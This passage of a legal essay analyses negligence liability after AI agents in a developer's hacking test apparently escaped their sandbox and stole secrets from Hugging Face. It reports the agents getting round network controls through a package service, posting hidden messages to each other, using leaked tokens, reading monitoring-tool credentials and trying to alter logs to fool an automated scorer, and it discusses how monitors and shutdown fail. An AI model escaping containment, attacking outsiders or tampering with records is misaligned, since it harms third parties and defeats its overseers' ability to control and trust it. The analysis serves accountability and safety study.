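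A court could not award Delangue's proposal as compensatory damages, because it would mostly benefit people other than Hugging Face. The two companies could agree to something similar in a settlement, which can include terms a court would not order. But the figure is not a reliable estimate of what the intrusion cost Hugging Face.

### Extending the duty to criminal behaviour by agents

Ramakrishnan thinks existing law leaves some victims without a remedy they obviously ought to have, and calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding someone. Because the victim has lost only money, the developer ordinarily owed them no duty to prevent the loss, even if it was careless.

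He compares this with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, and few people would think that unfair. The current rules on duty do not distinguish this case from that of the fraudulent agent, although the two seem very different.

In another of his examples, which is close to the events at Hugging Face, a model malfunctions by repeatedly accessing somebody's online database. It destroys nothing, but the owner spends a lot of money understanding the threat and protecting itself. If the law treated models as capable of committing violations, this could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against hacking, but the developer would still owe the owner nothing in tort.

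Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents that commit what would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This is narrower than vicarious liability, under which a developer could be liable for its agent's wrongs much as an employer is for an employee's. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

Some of his reasons apply better to fraud than to hacking. He notes that courts have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when they depend heavily on the defendant's care. That describes a person deceived by a chatbot better than a technology company with its own security team. In the auditor case, the California Supreme Court treated the investors' ability to protect themselves as a factor against their claim. He also argues that developers should not be able to deny a responsibility they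 accepted in voluntary commitments to governments, but he concedes that a victim may be unable to show that it relied on those commitments.

His better argument is that the developer created both the agent and its tendency to misbehave. He supports it with *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let the victim of a fraud sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that there was a special risk of fraud. Hugging Face could make a similar argument, because OpenAI's responders knew by 27 June that agents were misusing the package service. But the decision concerned a human employee, and a dissenting judge thought the loss was purely economic and should not have been recoverable.

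The proposal's wording is also a problem, because a developer does not release an agent that it uses only internally. Ramakrishnan elsewhere includes developers who lose control of a model, and a court adopting his proposal would need to do the same. Otherwise the new duty would not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

Suppose an agent on an internal test uses a stolen password to copy a company's private code. It changes nothing, but the company spends $2 million confirming that. Under current California law, the company would probably recover none of it. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would let it recover if the developer had been careless, because a person who did the same thing deliberately would be committing a crime. This seems right, because the company is the direct target and its claim would no longer depend on whether investigators find an altered file.

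Suppose the agent knocks a hosting company offline for a day, and 10,000 businesses that depend on it lose sales. The host can already claim for the loss of its servers. The businesses have suffered pure economic loss, but it resulted from something that would be a crime if a person did it. If that is enough to let them sue, all 10,000 can, and perhaps their suppliers can too. The gas leak raised the same problem, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in a 1931 case about auditors of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

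Because of this objection, Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss. But his proposal is mainly about what the agent did and doesn't settle who can sue. A sensible limit would be to protect only the person who would have been the direct victim of the crime or tort. The owner of the computers the agent entered could then claim, but the owner's customers could not.

This would answer most of the objection, though an agent could still break into thousands of systems in one run, and each owner would decide how much to spend on investigating. Courts could limit recovery to reasonable costs, and they would also need to exclude trivial misconduct. In May, an OpenAI agent used an exposed access token to look for a missing file. That may be unlawful for a person to do, but it is hard to see why it alone should support a lawsuit.

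A California court might still prefer to leave the change to the legislature. Cuéllar noted that lawmakers had already done something similar for oil spills. Under a California statute, people who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources can recover lost profits after a spill without proving fault. Lawmakers could write a comparable rule for computer intrusions, covering the owner's reasonable investigation costs but not anyone else's lost sales.

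## How courts would measure reasonable care for agentic systems

Once a court finds that the developer owed a duty, the jury has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide for themselves how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. No decided case involves an escaped agent, so lawyers will argue from general tests of care, industry practice, published guidance and the developer's own documents, which do not always support the same conclusion.

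### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor while a tug's crew was adjusting mooring lines. It struck a tanker, began to leak, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps.

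Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. The missing precaution was someone to notice trouble and raise the alarm, so this old case is relevant to disputes about monitoring agents.

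Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so lawyers and economists usually compare the burden of a precaution with the *reduction* in expected harm it would bring. If the precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, omitting it is negligent when B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

In an invented example, a developer runs hacking tests all year and faces a 3% yearly chance that an agent will escape and cause a loss of $100 million. A strict network filter would cost $1 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. Omitting the filter is negligent because it would reduce the expected loss by $2 million, from $3 million to $1 million, which is more than it costs. Once the filter is in place, a round-the-clock watch team would cost another $3 million a year and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected loss by only $500,000, so reasonable care does not require the team, and if an agent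 escapes anyway, the victim recovers nothing in negligence for the $100 million loss.

The calculation takes one precaution at a time, which matters because a developer could make buying neither the filter nor the watch team look sensible by presenting them as a package. Together, they cost $4 million and save $2.5 million. The plaintiff's lawyer will instead look for the cheapest single precaution the developer omitted that would have made a difference.

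Some real figures now exist for both sides of the formula. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. If a test used $1 million of computing, monitoring it would cost about $200,000. For a possible loss of $100 million, that expense would be justified if it lowered the chance of the loss by more than 0.2 percentage points.

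Based on a replay of the activity recorded in July, OpenAI estimates that the new system would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. These numbers seem to favor monitoring strongly, but they come from OpenAI, which knew what it was looking for when it ran the replay, and the 20% does not include the staff who answer the alerts. Isolation seems to be more expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research.

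Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. The Third Restatement lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in negligence, but it does not require anyone to multiply them. The formula is more useful to lawyers and expert witnesses, who can use it to show which facts the dispute depends on.

### Uncertain probabilities and the value of the test

The probability is the hardest number to find. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but courts cannot calculate a rate from that allegation without the number of runs. Past rates may also be a poor guide to a new and more capable model.

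In the invented example, the network filter removes two thirds of the risk, so it is worth its $1 million only if the chance of harm without it is above 1.5%. If the victim's expert puts that chance at 3% and the developer's expert puts it at 1%, the filter is worth buying under the first estimate but not the second.

Uncertainty about the chance of harm does not in itself excuse the developer, because it does not reduce the expected loss. If the developer thought the chance was equally likely to be 0.5% or 5.5%, it should have acted on the average, 3%, and bought the filter.

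Rare disasters can change the result even more. Suppose one escape in ten would cost $10 billion and the other nine would still cost $100 million each. The average loss per escape would then be $1.09 billion. The watch team would cost $3 million and save about $5.5 million in expected losses, so omitting it becomes negligent. The result therefore depends heavily on outcomes for which there is very little evidence, and a court should count only those that a sensible developer would have foreseen.

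A court may well also exclude losses that the developer had no duty to prevent, such as the lost sales of businesses that depend on the victim. If $60 million of the $100 million were pure economic loss of this kind, the filter would prevent only $800,000 of the expected harm that the court counts, and the developer could lawfully omit it. This result is uncomfortable because the excluded losses are just as real.

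A precaution's burden includes any information the test loses because of it. Suppose the filter blocks tools that agents need, and the test therefore misses a dangerous ability that the developer would have fixed before release. If finding that ability is worth $1.5 million to the public, the filter's full burden is $2.5 million, more than the $2 million it saves. Under the Second Restatement, courts should consider the social value of what the defendant was trying to achieve. That should help a developer more if its test protects the public than if it produces a number for a product launch.

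A test's value weighs against taking a precaution only to the extent that the precaution would reduce that value. A developer can't excuse its failure to read logs by pointing to the test's importance, because reading them would hardly have changed the test's results.

### Custom and superior knowledge

A developer whose agents escaped will probably argue that its safeguards were normal for the industry. Judge Learned Hand dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving radio forecasts of the storm, but these two had no working receivers, which most tug owners did not supply. Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a reliable set was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

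Custom remains useful evidence of reasonable care. California jurors may consider what others in the field normally do, but it does not bind them. A developer that omits a precaution all its competitors take will have serious difficulty defending itself, since their practice shows that the precaution is affordable. A developer that follows industry practice is in a better position but can still be found negligent. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care, so OpenAI's point that every major lab has identified the same problem is a reason to ask whether the whole industry was careless.

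Hand's reasoning applies most easily to precautions that already exist and cost little. In July OpenAI already had software for reading its agents' reasoning but mostly used it elsewhere, like a company that had fitted radios to only some of its tugs.

The developer's own knowledge can raise the standard further. Under the Third Restatement, courts consider skill or knowledge above the ordinary level as one of the circumstances. Choi writes that the law judges racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers alike, which is right about the teenager, but a court would take the racing driver's extra skill into account. Similarly, a developer that has watched its agents break out of one environment has to plan the next test with that in mind, even if a competitor without that experience could reasonably have taken fewer precautions.

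Choi thinks a reasonable AI developer would not have to adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. That seems fair when the finding comes from someone else's recent paper, but much less convincing when the developer's own researchers made the finding and told their managers.

Holding developers liable for risks they know about could tempt them to investigate less. The objective standard limits this temptation because it also holds them responsible for risks a reasonable developer would have discovered. However, plaintiffs will find it easier to prove that a developer knew about a risk it had documented than that it should have discovered an undocumented one.

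### A professional standard of care

Medical malpractice is the main exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. The profession's own practice usually sets the standard of care, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school of thought is not negligent just because most doctors disagree.

Choi argues that this customary standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care, because their methods are changing quickly and differ between companies and uses. He gives the example of software, where long efforts to define reasonable development practices have produced rival factions and little evidence that any approach is safer than another. Under a customary standard, experts would still have to explain in court what the industry does, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

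In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes licensing AI engineers, having them develop technical standards and making them liable for malpractice. She aims partly to move control over safety from companies to engineers, who could then refuse on professional grounds to cut corners.

The danger is that industry insiders would define reasonable care. Only a few companies test the most capable agents, so most people who know what is customary work for one of them or used to. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that three of these companies, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Choi sees the industry's small size and similar methods as reasons to expect agreement on good standards, but they also make it easier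 for companies to agree on standards that are convenient for them.

Suppose every large developer ran its hacking tests without live monitoring. A jury applying the ordinary standard of reasonable care could find all of them negligent. Under a professional standard, each could defend itself by showing that the others did the same.

The reasons for deferring to doctors are also weaker for AI developers. A patient chooses a doctor and consents to treatment, but a stranger whose server an agent enters has done neither. Even in medicine, deference has limits. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient in her early thirties a simple, inexpensive and harmless glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

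A professional standard might work in a dispute between a developer and a business customer that hired it for its expertise. In suits by injured strangers, courts would do better to let experts testify about industry practice and let the jury decide whether that practice was good enough.

### Federal guidance on securing agents

Government guidance could supply a standard that does not depend on industry practice, but very little of it covered agents until late 2026. According to Pillsbury (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, launched an initiative on AI agents in January and February and asked for public comments on how to secure them. It was still collecting comments that spring.

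On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. It calls them "super intelligence" agents, using the Trump administration's term for AI. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests.

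Much of the guidance is specific enough to use in court. Developers should give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use infrastructure, and limit network access to a list of approved destinations through a monitored gateway. They should build ways to stop agents quickly and design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. That assumption would make it hard for a developer to claim that an agent's escape was a surprise. After an incident, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should check before restarting that their strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the agent's actions. They should also notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised.

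That summary, written by lawyers, predicts that the practices will become the benchmark for reasonableness even though the document says it is not legal or compliance guidance. This is plausible, because a jury will want something concrete and three federal agencies are more persuasive than a hired expert. But guidance is only evidence, and as Choi explains, following a good standard is persuasive but not automatic proof that a developer was careful. Departing from one helps the plaintiff but doesn't settle the case, unless a statute gives the standard more force.

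Parties could also dispute what compliance means. The document calls for single-use infrastructure and strict lists of approved destinations only "where possible". It also says that some practices may depend on an incident's severity, but leaves severity scoring to future work. More detail may come, since MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's main incident-response guidance and to convene a group on monitoring and containing agents. Agent developers would take part in that group, so federal guidance will not be fully independent of the industry either.

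The October document is much less useful to anyone suing over the July intrusion, because a jury has to judge OpenAI by what a careful developer would have done in July. A plaintiff would do better to cite the older guidance it draws on. NIST, NSA and CISA link most of their technical controls to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024. Limiting access and restricting network connections were standard advice long before any agent reached Hugging Face. The recommendation to tell agents the limits of their task in their instructions has no such link, so OpenAI could more easily argue that it was new.

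### A developer's own policies as evidence

In California, an employer's safety rules are evidence of what reasonable care requires. The state's Supreme Court said so in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a speeding police car. Breaking such a rule suggests that the company knew of a risk and thought the precaution practical. It does not prove negligence, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. OpenAI (2026), for example, describes some of its practices as going beyond current legal requirements. Treating every internal rule as binding would also discourage companies from writing them.

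A policy can also require too little. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, but requires safeguards during development only for a model with "Critical" capability. In August 2026, after the intrusion, OpenAI first said that a model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. If its July models were only at High, the company may have followed this part of its policy while running them with few safeguards in an internal test, and a jury could still find the test careless.

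OpenAI changed its position on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators and companies have long used safety cases in fields such as nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields.

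The proposed process, described in 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, is quite demanding. A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case would look for flaws in it and write a dissent. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Either side could use these documents in a later lawsuit. A careful safety case would show that the developer had considered escape and had reasons to believe its barriers would hold, but a jury would still have to decide whether those reasons were good and whether staff did what the safety case said they would do. If the dissent had identified the weakness that the agent later used, it could be the plaintiff's best exhibit, and the developer would need to show why it was reasonable to go ahead.

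Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal or external deployment of a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a rule about continuing training runs would not clearly have applied to them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, calls training frontier models without live internet access "the responsible approach" and says that the July incident showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. If an agent entered a plaintiff's computers in 2027, the plaintiff would certainly quote the paper.

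Hugging Face probably could not use it in the same way. California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with precautions that the defendant took after the event, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. Courts sometimes admit such evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that the precaution was impossible. The rule does not protect OpenAI's policies from before July.

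### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard of care specific to agents, the "Reasonable Agent Standard", which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. It would require developers to build four features into an agent: a request for confirmation before any high-risk act, clear information about uncertainty and sources, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that reveal tampering. High-risk acts include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.

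In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. He had authorised the goal but had never seen this way of reaching it, and a request for confirmation would have given him the chance to refuse.

The proposal's main attraction is that a court can check whether these features exist without judging a model's outputs. But a developer could implement all four badly, so an expert would still have to assess their quality. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions or users' behaviour, and that people may get used to clicking through confirmation requests.

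The confirmation rule fits the Davos case because the user knew what he wanted and his own money was at stake. In an internal hacking test, nobody is in that position. The developer has told the agent to break into a practice target, so a supervisor would have to approve one break-in after another. With more than a thousand agents running at once, the supervisor would soon be approving them out of habit.

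Asking for approval to attack systems outside the test is pointless because the answer should always be no. A developer should block such attacks with software that the agent can't change. The developer also has no right to accept the risk for anyone else. The man in Davos could have agreed to spend his own money, but an OpenAI employee could not have consented to an attack on Hugging Face's servers, and approving one would only have made OpenAI's legal position worse.

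Yao's framework mostly divides responsibility between the user who gives an instruction and the company that built the agent, but in internal use these are the same company. The framework's other requirements apply better to internal use. Regular checks on what an agent is trying to do could catch one that has stopped working on its practice target and started looking for a way out, and a second model could make these checks faster than a person. Reliable logs are at least as useful in a test as in a product. But the framework does not require the developer to warn outsiders, and an outsider under attack needs a warning more than a confirmation screen. NIST, NSA and CISA include such warnings among their ten practices.

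## Isolation, monitoring and response as three grounds of breach

To prove breach, the victim of an escaped agent has to identify something the developer's staff should have done differently. Showing that the agents behaved badly isn't enough, since the claim is about the company's care. For the same reason, the company can't defend itself by blaming the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in effect since January 2026, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that its own precautions were reasonable.

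OpenAI has published enough about the July intrusion at Hugging Face to illustrate such a claim. A claimant could argue that OpenAI was careless in isolating its agents, in monitoring them, or in responding to warning signs, and proving any one of these would establish breach.

### Isolation

1. OpenAI knew that its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks.
2. It removed safeguards that would have made the models less likely to attack outsiders.
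3. The safety of outsiders then depended mainly on a barrier that contained a route to the internet.
4. OpenAI could have used a stronger barrier at a cost that the risk justified.
5. A careful developer would therefore have used the stronger barrier.

OpenAI can hardly deny that it knew what the models could do, because the test was meant to measure their capabilities. The California Attorney General adds that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a more specific warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. A claimant would need the warning itself, or a witness to it, because a newspaper's account would prove little in court.

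In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil writes that Hugging Face's strongest argument is that OpenAI was careless to remove the safeguards. He still doubts it would succeed, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits of testing a less constrained model. OpenAI also took precautions that he calls "not obviously careless". It wrote rules against conduct like the hack, trained its models to follow them, and tightly restricted the test's network access.

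However, Weil wrote within days of OpenAI's first announcement, a month before the technical report revealed the June alert and the decision to let the run continue. He is probably right about the safeguards, since a test with all of them on would have measured something else. His argument is weaker on isolation, because a developer that removes one protection has more reason to strengthen the others.

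The package service was clearly the weak point in the barrier. OpenAI says that on 9 July its network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox and was trying to reach the internet. The agent then got around those controls by going through the package service.

Premise 4, that a stronger barrier was worth its cost, needs the most proof. The claimant would argue that OpenAI could have installed the necessary software before the test, or loaded the package service in advance and then disconnected it from the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI answers that some of its research needed browsing or new software. That explains why some agents had network access, but the claimant would ask what this test required.

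OpenAI has since removed the package service from the research environment. California's rule on later precautions would probably stop the claimant from using the removal to prove negligence. But if OpenAI told the jury that its tests could not run without the service, the claimant could use the removal to contradict that claim.

The claimant doesn't have to show that OpenAI should have found the particular weaknesses its agents used to escape the sandbox. The developer's best reply is that those weaknesses were previously unknown. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents chained them together to escape a sandbox OpenAI had tested and validated. But complex software often contains undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find them, so it should have planned for the possibility that they would succeed.

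The reply is much stronger for the escapes in May and June than for the one in July. When the tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package service once. Its timeline also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July. These suggest that the repair had stopped the old method, but that something in the research environment was still trying to get out. A jury could reasonably find that OpenAI should have cut the service off from the internet by then, even if the original design was defensible.

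### Monitoring

1. For weeks before the intrusion, agents left signs of misbehaviour in OpenAI's systems.
2. OpenAI already had software that could recognise such signs.
3. Running it on the hacking tests, with staff to answer the alerts, would have cost little compared with the risk.
4. OpenAI had reason to think that these tests needed it.
5. A careful developer would therefore have monitored them.

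There were many warning signs. Agents left their first known unauthorised file in the package service on 20 April, and their first message to each other on 12 May. In July, they had internet access for just over three days before they obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. A non-expert could have understood some of what they wrote, such as one agent's reasoning that included the words "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token".

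AI News reports that OpenAI had also called for similar monitoring of internal coding agents to become standard practice across the industry. The claimant would ask why OpenAI considered this necessary for coding agents but not for a hacking agent.

The most obvious defence to a claim of inadequate monitoring is that there were too many logs to review. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes a letter in which Republican attorneys general cited reports that employees sometimes struggled to oversee several fast-moving tests producing enormous amounts of data. This helps explain the failure but is a weak excuse, because OpenAI chose how many tests to run at once. Software can also review most of the logs. In the monitoring system that OpenAI built after the incident, detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity as it produces each small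 piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more.

False alarms give the developer a better reply, but its strength depends on the monitor's error rate. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a week and agents seriously misbehave in 10 of them. A monitor that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alerts. At half an hour each, checking them takes about 55 hours, which two employees could manage. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% instead, it will raise about 1,008 alerts, and checking them will take about 13 employees. About 99 in every 100 of those alerts will be false, so the employees may well dismiss a real one by mistake.

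Hacking tests make the problem worse because the agents are supposed to attack something, so an alert for every attack would be useless. Alerting on any contact with a system outside the test should produce far fewer false alarms, because such contact is suspicious whatever the agent is doing.

A developer could also argue that monitoring fails when models hide their conduct. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their actions, mainly to fool the automated scorer. But none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, and the agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning.

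The argument may be stronger in future cases. A model penalised in training for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but continue to cheat. A developer that trains a model this way should rely more on network records that the agent can't edit, and should keep its monitoring tools out of the agent's reach. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

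Even a good monitor will miss some misconduct. OpenAI replayed earlier episodes in which an internal model had misbehaved, but with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, a model explored other running machines and tried, without good reason, to enter some that belonged to other employees. The same behavior in a hacking test could be the first sign of an escape.

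The weakest premise is that OpenAI had reason to think these tests needed monitoring. The company says it focused monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered riskiest because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A hacking test also involved advanced abilities and tools, but OpenAI presumably relied on the sandbox to control network access. That reliance was defensible in April but much less so after late May, when an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

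The claim would be stronger if OpenAI had switched monitoring off. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent by state attorneys general in August, quotes a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. Disconnecting a monitor is harder to excuse than failing to extend one to a new kind of work. But the letter relies on press reports, and a claimant would need OpenAI's records to prove the disconnection.

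OpenAI could also reply that its monitoring did raise an alert on 27 June and staff let the run continue, so further alerts might have changed nothing. That argument would be risky before a jury, because OpenAI would come close to admitting that its response was careless.

### Response

1. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network.
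2. They could have paused the run at little cost.
3. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July before it understood what the agents had been doing.
4. Once it knew or should have known that outsiders were in danger, it should have warned them.
5. OpenAI therefore responded less carefully than a reasonable developer would have.

OpenAI has conceded much of this. It admits that when the tests resumed, it did not yet understand what the message board and the unintended internet access meant for containment. Its technical report of 26 August states that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying blog post states that they "should" have. A claimant would quote the blog post, and OpenAI would emphasise "hindsight", since a jury has to judge the decision on what the company knew or should have known at the time.

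The agents had turned one internal service into a way around the network, so they were plainly not staying within their assigned environment. The best defence of the June decision is that the activity looked internal. The alert concerned scanning inside OpenAI's own research environment, which is not surprising during a hacking test, and the on-call staff may have seen no danger to anyone outside. But the developer could have paused the run while someone investigated and resumed it afterwards, with a delay to some test results.

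OpenAI also points out that its incident response leaders did not know about the message board in early July. This is unlikely to help much, because California's Civil Code generally treats a company as knowing what its employees know and should have passed on. One team had noticed the forbidden internet access in May and responders had identified the message board in June, so a jury could blame OpenAI for failing to connect the two findings.

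The company did better at keeping records. On 5 July it preserved the compromised service's storage before rebuilding the service, although the rebuild cleared the message board from the live system. Preserving records rarely prevents the original harm, but it can help a victim find out what the agents took and spend less on the investigation.

The weakest premise is that OpenAI should have warned outsiders, because it may not have known in time that anyone needed a warning. The strongest argument for breach is that it should have paused the run in June or waited longer before restarting in July. Doing so required no new technology or prediction about unknown software flaws, only that someone read the alert and decide to stop.

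### When a developer must warn outsiders

American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts makes an exception for people who created the danger. Someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, of a kind characteristic of that conduct, must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if the earlier conduct was not careless.

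In *Montgomery v. National Convoy & Trucking* (1937), two trucks stalled, through no fault of their drivers, on an icy road in South Carolina just beyond the top of a hill. A car came over the hill and slid into one of them. The truck drivers were to blame for failing to put a warning at the top of the hill, where approaching drivers could still have stopped.

The rule matters to an AI developer because, even if a jury decided that the agents' escape was nobody's fault, the developer would still have to act once it knew, or should have known, that they had escaped. The developer's duty to pause its own test doesn't depend on this rule. Continuing to run an agent is the developer's own conduct, so the ordinary duty of care applies.

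A warning is most useful when stopping the agents doesn't end the danger. OpenAI's agents left Hugging Face credentials in another person's account on an outside service, where someone else might have found and used them even after the agents stopped. The warning also has to arrive while the victim can still use it, as in *Montgomery*.

Hugging Face's claim for failure to warn is weak because OpenAI contacted the company on the day it found the stolen credentials, when the attack was already over. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI should have discovered the attack between 11 and 13 July, which is a claim about monitoring. A victim that OpenAI knew about but told late, as may have happened with Australia's Medicare portal, would have a better argument. But the Restatement's rule covers only physical harm, so a victim that lost only the secrecy of its data would again struggle to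 establish a duty.

The duty is also much more doubtful when the danger comes from a user. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people killed and injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven suits against OpenAI. They allege, among other things, that it failed to tell the authorities about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. They have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to protect the victims from someone else, which normally requires a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. The victim of a developer's own test doesn't have to prove such a relationship, because the developer created the danger.

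### Automatic shutdown and human review

About three days passed between the agents' escape and their first theft of secrets from Hugging Face, so a person who checked the alerts once a day could have stopped them. The claimant therefore doesn't have to argue that reasonable care required automatic shutdown in July.

Other incidents left less time to respond. On 19 July, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets less than three hours after the first alert. Responders took about twice that long to begin stopping the tests. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that, because the training run of 20 September did not stop automatically, it continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an agent's escape.

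Human responders can be faster. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, detected an OpenAI model using outside accounts without permission during a test on 28 July. The institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. A claimant could use this to show how quickly a prepared team can respond, although the incident was much smaller than the one at Hugging Face.

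Automatic shutdown can disrupt research. In the invented example above, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of tests would interrupt about 100 a week. That is tolerable if the developer can resume them, but a monitor that interrupted 1,000 a week might ruin the research. The software must also identify which run to stop. On 19 July, the alert concerned unusual use of credentials, and responders only later connected it to the hacking tests.

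For severe alerts, it seems most sensible to pause the run automatically and let a person decide whether to resume it. A slow review then loses the developer some computing time, but it would expose outsiders to harm if the run continued until somebody stopped it.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. A jury could not judge OpenAI's conduct in July by these later measures, but it could ask why the company was running more than a thousand agents without a reliable way to stop them at the weekend.

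### Whether the test itself was negligent

California goes further in its lawsuit, arguing that testing without proper safeguards could harm the public more than it benefits society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state's claim is for public nuisance, but a negligence claimant could similarly argue that a careful developer would not have run the test at all.

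Courts usually ask whether the defendant carried out an activity carefully and seldom hold that a lawful activity was negligent in itself. A claim that developers should never run hacking tests without safeguards would very likely fail, because these tests help them decide what protections a model needs before release.

That justification only partly fits the July test. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, so it did not need the results to decide how to protect customers from that model. OpenAI could answer that its own staff were using the model and that the results would help it prepare for later models. Both are good reasons to test the model at some point, but neither explains why the test could not wait for a better sandbox.

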